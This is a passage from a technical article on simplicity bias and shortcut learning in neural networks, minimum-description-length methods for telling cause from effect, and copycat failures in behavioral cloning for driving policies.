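*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. A model can often predict the next word from a memorized phrase, a grammatical template or the general topic. Learning any one of these immediately lowers the loss, even if the model has not learned the features that require reasoning.

Gradient descent does not seem to be necessary for simplicity bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained without gradients generalized as often as those trained with them. It also cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that language models with random weights already favor low-complexity sequences. Training can still add its own bias, and Mingard and colleagues say their results allow for this.

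### Digits joined to objects

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how completely one feature can displace another. They made each image by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image identified the class. The training set had 50,000 of these images and the test set had 10,000.

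Four standard image networks learned the task with 100% accuracy. To find out which half they used, the experimenters replaced the digit with one from a randomly chosen image and left the object in place. Accuracy fell to chance. When they randomized the object instead, the networks' outputs, including their confidence, stayed essentially the same. The networks could learn the objects, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs.

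Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where they could control the features exactly. The simple feature was a number whose sign gave the class. The complex features were numbers along which the classes alternated in several bands. When the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the simple one. They also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature and one three-band feature. The weights on the banded feature hardly move from their starting values, while those on the simple feature grow until they are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic terms.

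In another test, the simple feature predicted the class only 95% of the time, while features with seven bands predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the remaining examples in a way that did not generalize, presumably by memorizing them. With the simple feature removed, the same networks learned the banded features from the same number of examples and scored 100%.

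This looks like a stronger preference than a description-length score would produce, but the experiment does not establish that it is. The simple feature was uninformative on a tenth of the examples, and the simple rule would need one extra bit to encode the label of each. The score would therefore favor the banded rule once the number of examples exceeded ten times that rule's extra length in bits. Shah and colleagues' results do not give that length, because they measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) also note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of such extreme bias use partly artificial datasets, because there is no general definition of a feature that would identify the alternatives in ordinary data.

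Yunis returned to the joined images and trained a small four-layer network in rounds. The first round was ordinary training. Yunis then decomposed each weight matrix into directions ranked by strength, stored the three strongest, and started again with fresh weights. During the new round, the training procedure removed any component of the weights or gradients along the stored directions. Each later round added three more directions to those stored.

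In the early rounds, replacing an image's digit with one from the other class made the network wrong almost every time, while swapping the object changed nothing. In the late rounds, swapping the object caused errors on at least 60% of images, and swapping the digit caused errors on fewer than half. Similarly, the first layer's two strongest directions were digit detectors in the first round, but by the late rounds only fine detail from the digit half remained and the network had started to respond to the object half.

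Shah and colleagues' swaps show what a network's outputs use, but not what its internal layers contain. Yunis tested the layers with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the object's class from a network's internal activity. The probe was right 65.1% of the time for five networks from early rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. For five from late rounds, it was right 69.3% of the time, but with a spread of 3.9 points. The networks that ignored the object in their answers still carried some information about it. That information may not come from training, since even untrained layers pass on part of their input.

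Yunis did not recover the object from the original network either. Each round trained a new network under a growing restriction that eventually destroyed much of the digit signal. The experiment shows that a network can learn the neglected feature while the easy one is still in the image, without labels identifying which is which. The method did not carry over to larger image networks, where an ensemble trained this way scored 30.4% on a transfer test, compared with 29.8% for an ensemble trained from different random starting points.

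### Several meanings of "simple"

The experiments so far have measured simplicity by compressed length, by the shape of a boundary and, in Yunis's case, by the strongest directions in a weight matrix. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several more definitions from the literature and expects most of them to agree except on specially constructed functions. The brake-light rule is short, uses few pixels and needs only one threshold on their brightness, so it is simple by almost any of these definitions.

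Two rules on 20-bit strings show how the measures can disagree. The parity rule outputs yes if the number of ones is odd. The majority rule outputs yes if at least three of five particular bits are ones.

| Measure | Parity of all 20 bits | Majority of 5 particular bits | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | No bits needed to list inputs | About 14 bits to say which five | Parity |
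| Input variables used | 20 | 5 | Majority |
| Linearity | No single threshold works | One threshold on a sum | Majority |
| Average sensitivity | 20 | About 1.9 | Majority |
| Frequency | All at the highest level | About 70% at the lowest level | Majority |

The first row assumes a language in which adding bits, checking whether a number is odd and comparing a number with a threshold take about the same amount of code. Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. Changing any bit alters the parity, but changing one of the five bits alters the majority only when the other four are evenly split. Frequency refers to a standard way of writing a function of bits as a weighted sum of parities. A parity over many bits counts as a high frequency because changing any one of those bits flips its value.

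Results from neural networks do not match the first row. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that both transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and older recurrent networks reliably learned to compute the majority value of five bits out of 20 from 2,000 clean examples. By contrast, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that transformers struggle to learn parity.

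Paren's experiments show that training time can change whether a network learns a rule, even when the rule's length stays the same. The task was to compute the parity of nine bits out of 18, and it takes about 16 bits to specify which nine. After 10,000 training steps on 80,000 examples, a small transformer was right on only 50.6% of its training data. After 100,000 steps on the same number of examples, it was right on all the training and test data. The network could represent the rule and the data were sufficient, but the first training run was too short.

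In 2024, Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity, as Paren defines it, is the share of examples on which the feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. In the stop-and-go recordings, the light's predictivity is 98% and the obstacle's is 100%, but the light is much more available.

The more available feature can also be the one with the longer description. Suppose the brake light appears as a single pixel in a corner of the frame, while its reflection covers 500 pixels with an irregular outline. Both predict braking perfectly, and every pixel changes by the same amount. In an image of a million pixels, it takes about 20 bits to specify the single pixel and many more to describe the outline, so selecting by description length would favor the single pixel. In the weighted-sum model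 from earlier, trained on all the pixels, the reflection would contribute 500 times as much to the score as the single pixel.

The effect of availability depends on the model. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarize experiments by Hermann and colleagues in which nonlinear networks, especially deep ones, relied more on available shortcuts, while linear models showed no such bias. The weighted-sum model is linear and still favors the stronger signal, but its two signals always indicate the same answer. If they indicated different answers in some examples, enough further training could correct for the difference in strength.

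### How the architecture sets the bias

Teney and colleagues (2024) dispute that neural networks in general favor simple functions. They evaluated untrained networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and by compressibility. The three measures agreed closely, and the functions' complexity depended on how the network was built.

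Networks with the common ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, almost always computed simple functions. Adding layers or enlarging the weights didn't change this. With tanh or sine activations, either change made the functions much more complex. Complexity fell with residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, and with layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network. It rose with steps that multiply internal signals together. The number of neurons per layer had no effect.

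The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. In more ordinary designs, complexity at random weights correlated strongly with complexity after training.

This partly agrees with Mingard and colleagues, who could weaken the bias by changing the spread of the weights in tanh networks but found that doing so had little effect in ReLU networks. The disagreement is mainly about whether to call the bias a property of neural networks or of the components that engineers have settled on. For the choice between two rules, the second view fits the evidence better. Choosing an architecture is then like choosing a description language, and changing the architecture can change the prior odds.

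In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked which bias suits which task. They used an algorithm to design an activation function for each of more than 20 datasets, judging each function by how well newly trained networks generalized with it. For image classification, the resulting functions were very close to the ones already in use and improved accuracy only a little. When the task was to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, the new activation functions clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

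The new activation functions also helped on 16 tabular datasets, a type of data on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. A small change in a table entry, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. In the paper's tests of shortcut learning, different activation functions steered networks toward different image features. This supports the view that which predictive features a network uses depends on its architecture, although an activation function that favors complexity does not necessarily favor causal features.

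### Transformers and pretrained language models

Transformers contain several of the components that lower complexity, and Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers with random weights produce simple sequences. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports an extreme form of this, in which randomly initialized transformers tended strongly to predict the same token (the unit of text a model reads and writes) for different random inputs. The effect was stronger in a model with 1.2 billion weights than in much smaller ones, and it grew with input length. A constant function is about as simple as a function can be, but this bias was measured before training, and training has to move the model away from it.

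Peters and colleagues studied what happens after training when the inputs contain errors. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each bit with some probability *p* before the network received it. The best prediction from a corrupted string averages over the clean strings it might have come from, and averaging smooths out a rule's sharp changes. For a random rule on *n* bits, with *n* large, the average sensitivity of the best predictor is approximately

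$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right)$$

With no errors, this equals *n*/2, the sensitivity of the rule itself. If a quarter of the bits are wrong, it falls to about 0.3*n*. In 3,200 experiments on random rules using five to eight bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted inputs. They generally failed on clean inputs unless the best predictor was nearly the same as the true rule.

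That failure alone does not show a preference for simplicity, because the smoother function also predicts the training data better. Peters and colleagues therefore chose a rule for which the true function and the smoother one predicted corrupted data almost equally well, but the smoother one had far lower sensitivity. Transformers moved toward the smoother function. When the experimenters added a term to the loss that penalized low sensitivity, some transformers learned the true rule instead. This is close to a direct test of whether the preference decides the outcome in a near tie. However, the penalty worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and the training data had higher error rates than many natural datasets may have. Recurrent networks also failed to learn the true rule, but they did so by memorizing the training data.

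Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. Each feature was the parity of its own group of bits, and a feature was less available when its group was larger. With two features, both networks learned to use the more predictive one once they had at least 80,000 examples, provided that the transformer's training steps increased with the amount of data. This fits the pattern in which networks shift from the more available feature to the more predictive one as they get more data.

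The result was different with five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and one harder feature that was always right. If the errors of the easy features are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, so using the harder feature can improve accuracy a lot. With an unlimited supply of new examples and 100,000 training steps, the MLPs improved in every case, but the transformers often did worse than they had with 8,000 repeated examples, and they failed to learn the perfect feature when it was complex. Even with more data, a network can still miss the better rule if training ends too soon. Architecture may not be the only cause of the difference, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs and used different training settings.

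Biases other than the standard transformer's can also work. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced a transformer's nonlinear steps with functions fitted to one task, then trained new models from scratch with those functions frozen. On addition and nested arithmetic, the altered models learned two to three times as fast. Few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many altered models did worse than a standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but consistent, and they carried over better between datasets. Standard transformers therefore seem closer to a good bias for language than for arithmetic.

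The evidence for large pretrained models is less direct. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* reports that the outputs of three pretrained language models, GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, depend on a small subset of their input tokens. Average sensitivity, the measure that worked well for small transformers on strings of bits, does not fully explain this, so the paper proposes a different measure. Researchers consider dependence on few inputs one kind of simplicity, but counting the tokens that affect an output can't show whether a model relies on causes or their correlates.

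## When the shortest description is the causal one

The brake-light rule is short because a lit patch is easy to describe in a camera image, and that ease has nothing to do with causes. Some researchers in causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data, nevertheless argue that the shortest description of two variables follows the causal order. Their argument has a clear rationale and some success on real data, but it applies to descriptions of both variables, and a cloned policy describes only the expert's actions.

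### Two causal directions that fit one distribution

Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, illustrate the problem with the altitude and temperature of cities. Suppose a table lists 100 cities, 20 of them high and 80 low. Of the high cities, 80% are cold, and of the low cities, 20% are. One way to summarize the table is to give the share of high cities (20%) and then the share of cold cities at each altitude (80% and 20%). Another is to give the share of cold cities (32%) and then the share of high cities at each temperature (50% and about 6%). Both summaries use three numbers, and both reproduce the table. In general,

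$$P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(X, Y) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

where P(X, Y) is the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of the two variables. Each product is called a factorization of it.

The graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, so they imply the same statistical independences (here, none), and no independence test can tell them apart. Such tests can distinguish between some graphs with three or more variables. For example, two independent causes of the same effect usually become correlated among cases where the effect is the same, and a simple chain of causes does not produce that pattern.

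### Why the causal order should be shorter

Changing the share of high cities affects the two summaries differently. Suppose a second table has 40 high cities out of 100, in the same climate. As before, 80% of the high cities and 20% of the low ones are cold. But every number in the reverse summary changes. The share of cold cities rises from 32% to 44%, the share of high cities among the cold ones from 50% to 73%, and the share among the warm ones from 6% to 14%.

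This relies on the assumption, stated in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Parascandolo et al., 2018), that the process generating a system's variables consists of separate modules that do not inform or influence each other. A change in one module is therefore no reason for the others to change. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (Budhathoki and Vreeken, 2017) gives the example of a solar cell. Moving the cell into the shade changes how much radiation it receives, and replacing it with a better cell changes how it converts radiation into power. It is hard to think of an action that changes the distribution of power output without also changing what a given output indicates about the radiation.

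Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, turned this assumption into a statement about description length. They picture a source that emits values of X and a machine that converts each one into a value of Y. If nobody matched the machine to the source, a description of one should not help to describe the other. They therefore postulate that the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of P(cause) and P(effect | cause). If X causes Y, it follows that

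$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) \leq K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y)) + c$$

where the constant *c* does not depend on the distributions.

One of their examples shows where the extra bits in the wrong direction come from. In concrete terms, let X be a switch with two equally likely positions and Y a voltage. The voltage follows a bell curve of width σ, centered on μ + λ for one position and on μ − λ for the other. Suppose each number takes ten bits to specify:

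| | Switch causes voltage | Voltage causes switch |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the supposed cause | Fair coin: about 0 bits | Two peaks, from μ, λ and σ: 30 bits |
| Effect given the supposed cause | Two bell curves, from μ, λ and σ: 30 bits | S-shaped curve, from μ and λ/σ²: 20 bits |
| Total | 30 bits | 50 bits |

The S-shaped curve gives the probability of one switch position at each voltage. Its midpoint and steepness already follow from the shape of the two peaks, so describing the curve separately repeats them. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that this overlap is enough to reject the reverse direction, without computing the total for the other direction. If someone had set the midpoint and steepness independently of the peaks, the overlap would disappear and the voltage would be a plausible cause. The voltages at each switch position would then no longer form a bell curve.

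They support the general claim with a counting argument. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sources and 1,000 possible machines. Specifying one of each takes about 20 bits, ten for the source and ten for the machine. The distribution of the effect depends on both, as does the distribution of the cause given the effect, so each can take a million forms. Specifying these two distributions takes about 20 bits each, or 40 in total. They also prove that describing the wrong direction takes at most about twice as many bits as describing the right one, so this example is close to the worst case.

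### What the postulate adds to the algorithmic Markov condition

The postulate is stronger than the algorithmic Markov condition, which appears in the same paper and applies to individual objects, such as texts or datasets. Under this condition, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, only the object's effects can help compress it further. For example, if two people write down the same random-looking string of 1,000 bits, the match suggests that one copied the other or that both copied a third source. The match is weak evidence of copying if the string is the binary digits of π, because a short program produces them.

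The condition can reveal that two objects share a history, but not which of them came first. The reason is a theorem called the symmetry of information:

$$K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) \overset{+}{=} K(y) + K(x \mid y^*)$$

Here *x*\* is the shortest program for *x*, and the plus sign means that the two sides are equal up to a constant. A description of *x* saves as many bits on *y* as a description of *y* saves on *x*. Describing the cause and then the effect therefore takes as many bits as describing them in the reverse order. Marx and Vreeken explain that the condition identifies a graph only up to Markov equivalence.

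The postulate avoids this symmetry because it compares distributions and requires a separate description of each part. In the voltage example, someone who could reuse the description of the two peaks would get the midpoint and steepness of the S-shaped curve without extra bits. The reverse total would fall from 50 bits to 30, equal to the forward total.

Real data also contain noise, which takes bits to encode. Janzing and Schölkopf suggested comparing MDL totals for the data in each direction but doubted that this followed from their theory, since in a finite sample the observed values of X affect the estimates of both P(X) and P(Y | X). Marx and Vreeken supplied a justification for the ideal case in which the models are the true distributions. The expected total for X → Y is then

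$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) + H(P(X, Y))$$

up to a constant. The entropy *H* of the joint distribution is the same in both directions, so only the lengths of the models can decide between them. They warn that the model of the effect must not borrow information from the data on the supposed cause, because this could remove the difference.

### Comparing two regressions in bits

Marx and Vreeken (2017), in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*, built a practical method called SLOPE for pairs of numerical variables. It works as follows:

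1. Rescale both variables to the same range.
2. Fit linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential and reciprocal functions that predict Y from X. For each, count the bits for its parameters and for its errors, using a code that suits bell-shaped errors. Keep the function with the smallest total.
3. Where one value of X occurs with several values of Y, try fitting an additional function to those points. Keep it only if it reduces the total.
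4. Repeat the procedure to predict X from Y, and choose the direction with the shorter description.

The Tübingen benchmark is a collection of pairs of real-world variables whose causal direction is known. On the 98 pairs available when it was tested, SLOPE was right 82.4% of the time, with the pairs weighted as the benchmark specifies, while four competing methods scored between 56% and 71%. SLOPE was right on all of the 32 pairs with the highest confidence scores. The discrete method of Budhathoki and Vreeken was right on about 67% of 95 pairs.

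Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, later reran SLOPE and measured an accuracy of 73.3%. This was still the highest of the 21 methods and variants they compared, but SLOPE inferred the wrong causal direction for pairs that make up more than a quarter of the benchmark's weight.

They also question whether such results test the postulate at all. The inequality has two parts, the complexity of the cause and the complexity of the mechanism. SLOPE encodes each supposed cause as if its values were evenly spread, so the first part reflects little of the real distribution. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) makes a similar assumption and drops that part. Brogueira and Figueiredo measured what the cause's code contributes using AUROC, which scores how well a method ranks pairs by direction, with 50% for guessing.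 SLOPE scored 80.5% with both parts and 53.7% with the cause's code alone, so its success comes mostly from finding which variable is easier to predict from the other.

Their own method measures how many bits it takes to store the cause at a suitable precision. With this method, both parts were informative, and overall accuracy was 71.9%. In theory, when one part favors the wrong direction, the other should favor the right one more strongly, but the results did not show this.

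Some of SLOPE's accuracy may also come from an imbalance in the benchmark, which Brogueira and Figueiredo note has more discrete causes than discrete effects. The additional functions in step 3 help when values of the supposed cause repeat, and without them SLOPE's accuracy in the original test fell to 72.1%.

### Bayesian model selection

Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, express the independence of mechanisms as a prior. Their model for X → Y draws P(X) and P(Y | X) independently of each other, and their model for Y → X does the same for P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both directions start with a probability of one half. The method then compares their marginal likelihoods, where the marginal likelihood of a direction is the probability it gives the data, averaged over its prior:

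$$P(D \mid X \to Y) = \iint P(D \mid P_X, P_{Y \mid X})\; \pi(P_X)\; \pi(P_{Y \mid X})\; dP_X\, dP_{Y \mid X}$$

Here π is the prior on each part. The negative logarithm of this probability is a code length in bits, so the comparison resembles the one in MDL.

The averaging is essential because models that are flexible enough can reproduce any joint distribution in either direction, so their best fits are equally good. The average also depends on how much of the prior fits the data. If someone draws many switch-and-voltage systems at random and describes each one in reverse, the midpoint of the S-shaped curve always matches the midpoint between the peaks. A prior that draws the two parts of the reverse description independently rarely produces that match, so it gives such data a lower probability. Dhir and colleagues prove that two equally flexible models can give the same probability to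 every dataset only if independent parts in one direction remain independent when translated into the other.

Flexibility has a price, because the two models may overlap in the datasets they predict. Even if all the assumptions hold, the probability of choosing the wrong direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

where *TV*, the total variation distance between the models' predictions, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In a simulation with 100 datasets drawn from their own models, the estimated error was close to zero. On real pairs, the method's AUROC was 78.3%, the best in their comparison but far from perfect. The simulated error rate applies only to data that resemble the prior, and the real pairs evidently differ from it. Brogueira and Figueiredo left the method out of their own comparison on the ground that it trains on the dataset used to evaluate it.

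### Where the inference fails

All these methods assume that there is no hidden confounder. Janzing and Schölkopf describe a case that has one. A fixed hidden string of *n* random bits influences X and Y through the same simple mechanism, so that each is a noisy copy of the string. Describing the distributions of X and Y separately takes *n* bits each, or 2*n* bits in total for either causal direction. Describing the hidden string once and then the simple mechanism takes only about *n* bits. Under the postulate, this rules out both directions and points to a common cause. A program that compares only the two directions can't reach that conclusion, and chance differences in the sample may lead it to report one of them.

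The inference can also fail when the mechanism is tuned to its input. Suppose the voltages now come first, from a source with two peaks. Engineers build a classifier that labels each voltage with one peak or the other, choosing each label with exactly the probability that the voltage belongs to that peak. Label and voltage have the same joint distribution as switch and voltage, so the shortest description still starts with the label, even though the voltage now causes the label. Janzing and Schölkopf would count the engineers' work as a further causal link, between the source and the classifier, and their postulate assumes there is none. That assumption is doubtful for anything that training, practice or evolution has fitted to its surroundings, including an expert driver.

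Some relations have no asymmetry to detect. Marx and Vreeken (2021) mention linear relations in which the cause and the noise are both normally distributed. For example, if X has variance 1 and Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1, then X is also Y/2 plus noise that is independent of Y, so the two directions have the same form.

Causal direction is also hard to identify when Y is an exact function of X and no two values of X give the same Y. A program for the function can then be turned into a program for its inverse by adding a short instruction to search for the input that produces a given output. This makes the two conditional distributions about equally complex, so any substantial difference in complexity has to come from P(X) and P(Y). A complicated function may leave traces in P(Y) that reveal the direction, but an exact copy doesn't, because P(X) and P(Y) are identical and so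 are the two conditionals.

Finally, a practical code can rank the directions wrongly even when the ideal one would not. On one set of synthetic pairs, Brogueira and Figueiredo found that SLOPE was right 7% of the time and their own method 6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while two other methods were right every time. A code with unsuitable assumptions can therefore be systematically wrong, and nobody knows in advance which assumptions suit a new pair of variables.

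### Why this does not protect a cloned policy

A preference for short descriptions, however strong, does not guarantee that a learner will eventually prefer the driver's real reasons for braking, because the descriptions leave out the camera frames. In the two-part code described earlier, Alice and Bob both have the frames, so the total length covers only the rule and the actions. Behavioral cloning likewise never describes the frames. Including them would not change which rule gives the shortest total, because they would add the same length for every rule.

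Brogueira and Figueiredo point out that in ordinary regression, the description length of the input is a constant, so it drops out when models are compared. It remains in causal discovery because the two directions have different inputs. The light rule and the obstacle rule both predict actions from frames, so choosing between them is a regression problem. The postulate concerns a comparison between two orders of description, which is never part of learning the policy.

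Suppose the learner also had to explain when the light comes on, in the version where the light responds within the same frame and each frame is a separate example. With the bit counts assumed earlier, recognizing an obstacle takes 2,000 bits and linking the light to the action takes 20. In the causal order, the learner derives the action from the windshield view and the light from the action, for a total of 2,020 bits. Deriving the light from the windshield view and the action from the light takes the same number of bits.

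The light rule has lost its lead of 1,980 bits, because the learner now has to recognize obstacles under either rule. The two rules are now tied, because the light is an exact copy of the action and exchanging them doesn't change the description's length. Switching the light by hand would break the tie.

If the light lags by one frame, the light rule keeps its lead even in a complete description. The light now copies the previous action, and stating this takes 20 bits whichever rule predicts the current action. The total is 2,020 bits with the obstacle rule and 40 bits plus the bits needed to encode errors with the light rule. Before errors are counted, the gap is again 1,980 bits, so the crossover calculated earlier does not change. For a learner that sees one frame at a time, the driver's previous action is also a hidden confounder, as described earlier.

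An unreliable light would make the causal order easier to detect. Suppose the light responds within the frame, but the bulb fails on 1% of the frames in which the driver brakes. When the light is off, an obstacle in the windshield view still helps to predict braking. Once the driver's action is known, the obstacle does not help to predict the light. An independence test on the three variables could use this difference to reject the order in which the light determines the action. The faulty bulb also helps the policy learner, for the simpler reason that the light rule gets those frames wrong and its training error rises.

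## Imitators that copy the effects of the expert's actions

The brake light is one case of a wider problem in imitation learning. An expert's actions change what the expert sees next. Besides turning on the light, braking slows the car, tips its nose down and changes how fast the scene moves between frames. A policy can use any of these traces of the driver's last action as a shortcut.

### Why repeating the last action fits the recordings

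*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that imitators learn to repeat the expert's last action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations make the previous action easy to recover. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes on every frame until the light turns green and accelerates on every frame after that. In this recording, a rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only on the frame where the driver switches. But a car driven by this rule never moves if it starts with the brake on.

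Masking the dashboard still leaves information about the previous action in the input. Engineers often give a policy several past frames so it can estimate how fast other cars are moving. The same frames show whether its own car was slowing down, and therefore whether the driver was braking.

The rule is also very short. "Repeat the last action" needs no description of traffic lights or pedestrians, and it would work equally well for walking or flying. Its error rate falls as the frame rate rises. Like the lagging brake light, repetition fails on two frames per stop, or 0.2% of frames with one stop per thousand. At twice the frame rate, the same drive produces 2,000 frames but still only two failures, or 0.1%. The engineers have twice as much data but hardly any more evidence against the shortcut. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) also note in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*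 that copying becomes a worse problem at higher frame rates.

### What happens when the policy takes over

Every recorded frame shows the effects of the expert's last action. If the policy fails to brake on the first frame of a recorded stop, the brake light is on in the next frame anyway because the human driver braked. The policy can then match the driver until the stop ends by repeating the driver's last action. Held-out tests also use recordings, so the policy's errors don't affect the next frame there either.

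On the road, nothing corrects these imitators. Suppose a network mostly repeats its last action, but when an obstacle calls for a different one, it has a 5% chance per frame of switching.

1. A pedestrian steps out while the car is moving. The light is off, so there is a 95% chance that the network drives on.
2. If it drives on, the light is still off in the next frame. In a recording, it would now be on.
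3. The network again has a 95% chance of driving on, and this repeats until it happens to brake or the pedestrian is gone.

If the pedestrian stays in the road, the car drives on for an average of 19 frames before braking. At ten frames a second and 50 kilometers an hour, that is about 26 meters. If the pedestrian takes three seconds to cross, there is a 21% chance that the car never brakes. The same network makes fewer than two errors per stop on the recordings.

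*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite error, in which a car that brakes by mistake keeps braking. The paper traces reports of such latching in driving policies back to 2006.

A standard result, which Spencer and colleagues restate, limits how much damage such feedback can do. Let ε be the policy's error rate per step, *T* the number of steps, and J the total cost of a run, with each step costing at most 1. Then

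$$J(\text{policy}) \leq J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because there are *T* chances to make a first error, and each can spoil up to *T* steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the extra cost would be at most about *T*ε. For a drive of 1,000 frames and an error rate of 0.2%, *T*ε is 2, while *T*<sup>2</sup>ε is 2,000. Because 2,000 is more than the highest possible cost of the drive, the squared bound is uninformative even at a held-out accuracy of 99.8%.

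The policy can also go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) mentions work from 2021 on "delusions" in sequence models, which arise when a model treats past actions as observations rather than interventions. In the earlier variant where only the driver can see the cyclist, the driver's braking is good evidence of a cyclist. When the policy itself brakes, the braking is an intervention, do(brake), and is no evidence of a cyclist. A policy that learned from the driver's recordings will still treat its own braking as evidence of one.

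### Adding the previous action to the state

De Haan and colleagues tested whether a trace of the last action is enough to cause this failure. They added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, they added the action as an extra number. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they showed it as a small digit on the screen.

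For comparison, they trained policies with random noise in place of the extra number, or with the original screen. Both sets had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, which came from agents that had learned the tasks by trial and error.

All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policies given the digit had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score. Because the researchers changed little else, these tests are good evidence that the trace caused the worse performance.

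De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a comparison that Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It involved driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which learned from overhead images either with or without a record of the car's recent positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
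| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the data. It normally cannot fall below 1, so these figures are probably logarithms. As in Pong, the policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings. It is weaker evidence about the cause than their own tests, because nobody checked which part of the history the policy was using, and the collision counts vary widely.

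### Why the recordings did not reveal the causes

Independence tests can sometimes recover causal structure from recordings alone, so de Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar. Let *A* be the expert's action, X<sub>i</sub> one of the policy's inputs, and *Z* the confounder, which is again the state and action one step earlier. Once *Z* is known, only a real cause should still help to predict *A*. They measured this with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

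| Input | Information about the action | Information about the action once *Z* is known |
|---|---|---|
| First state variable (cause) | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second state variable (cause) | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

In the middle column, the previous action is more informative than one of the two causes, so choosing the inputs that correlate best with the action would not exclude it. In the last column, all three values are close to zero, so by the test's criterion, none of the inputs is a cause. The previous action is part of *Z*, so its true value there is exactly zero. The 0.027 bits must therefore be estimation error, and the values for both real causes are smaller than that error.

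The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic, so the car's previous position, velocity and action exactly determine its current position and velocity. Since the current state can be calculated from *Z*, observing it adds no information, even though the expert acts on it. Methods of this kind assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the causal graph. That assumption fails here because the independence comes from the physics of the car.

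De Haan and colleagues expect the same difficulty in many realistic tasks, because at least part of the state is usually predictable. A fixed goal, for example, is a cause of everything the expert does, but it never changes during a run, so the previous state already contains it.

A pedestrian who steps out without warning cannot be predicted from the previous frame, so the obstacle in the car example could pass the test. All the evidence would come from the rare frames where the situation changes, which are also the frames where repeating the last action fails.

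De Haan and colleagues tried a prior that favors fewer causes, but it doesn't solve the problem either. It could not separate the two rules for the car, and in MountainCar it favors copying, because the true rule uses two variables and the copying rule uses one. With the sign that their description of the prior requires, a graph with *k* causes has weight proportional to e<sup>−k</sup>, so the prior odds for the copying rule are about 2.7 to 1. Hopper has eleven state variables and three action variables. If the expert uses all eleven state variables and the copying rule uses the three action variables, the prior odds for copying are e<sup>8</sup>, or about 3,000 to 1.

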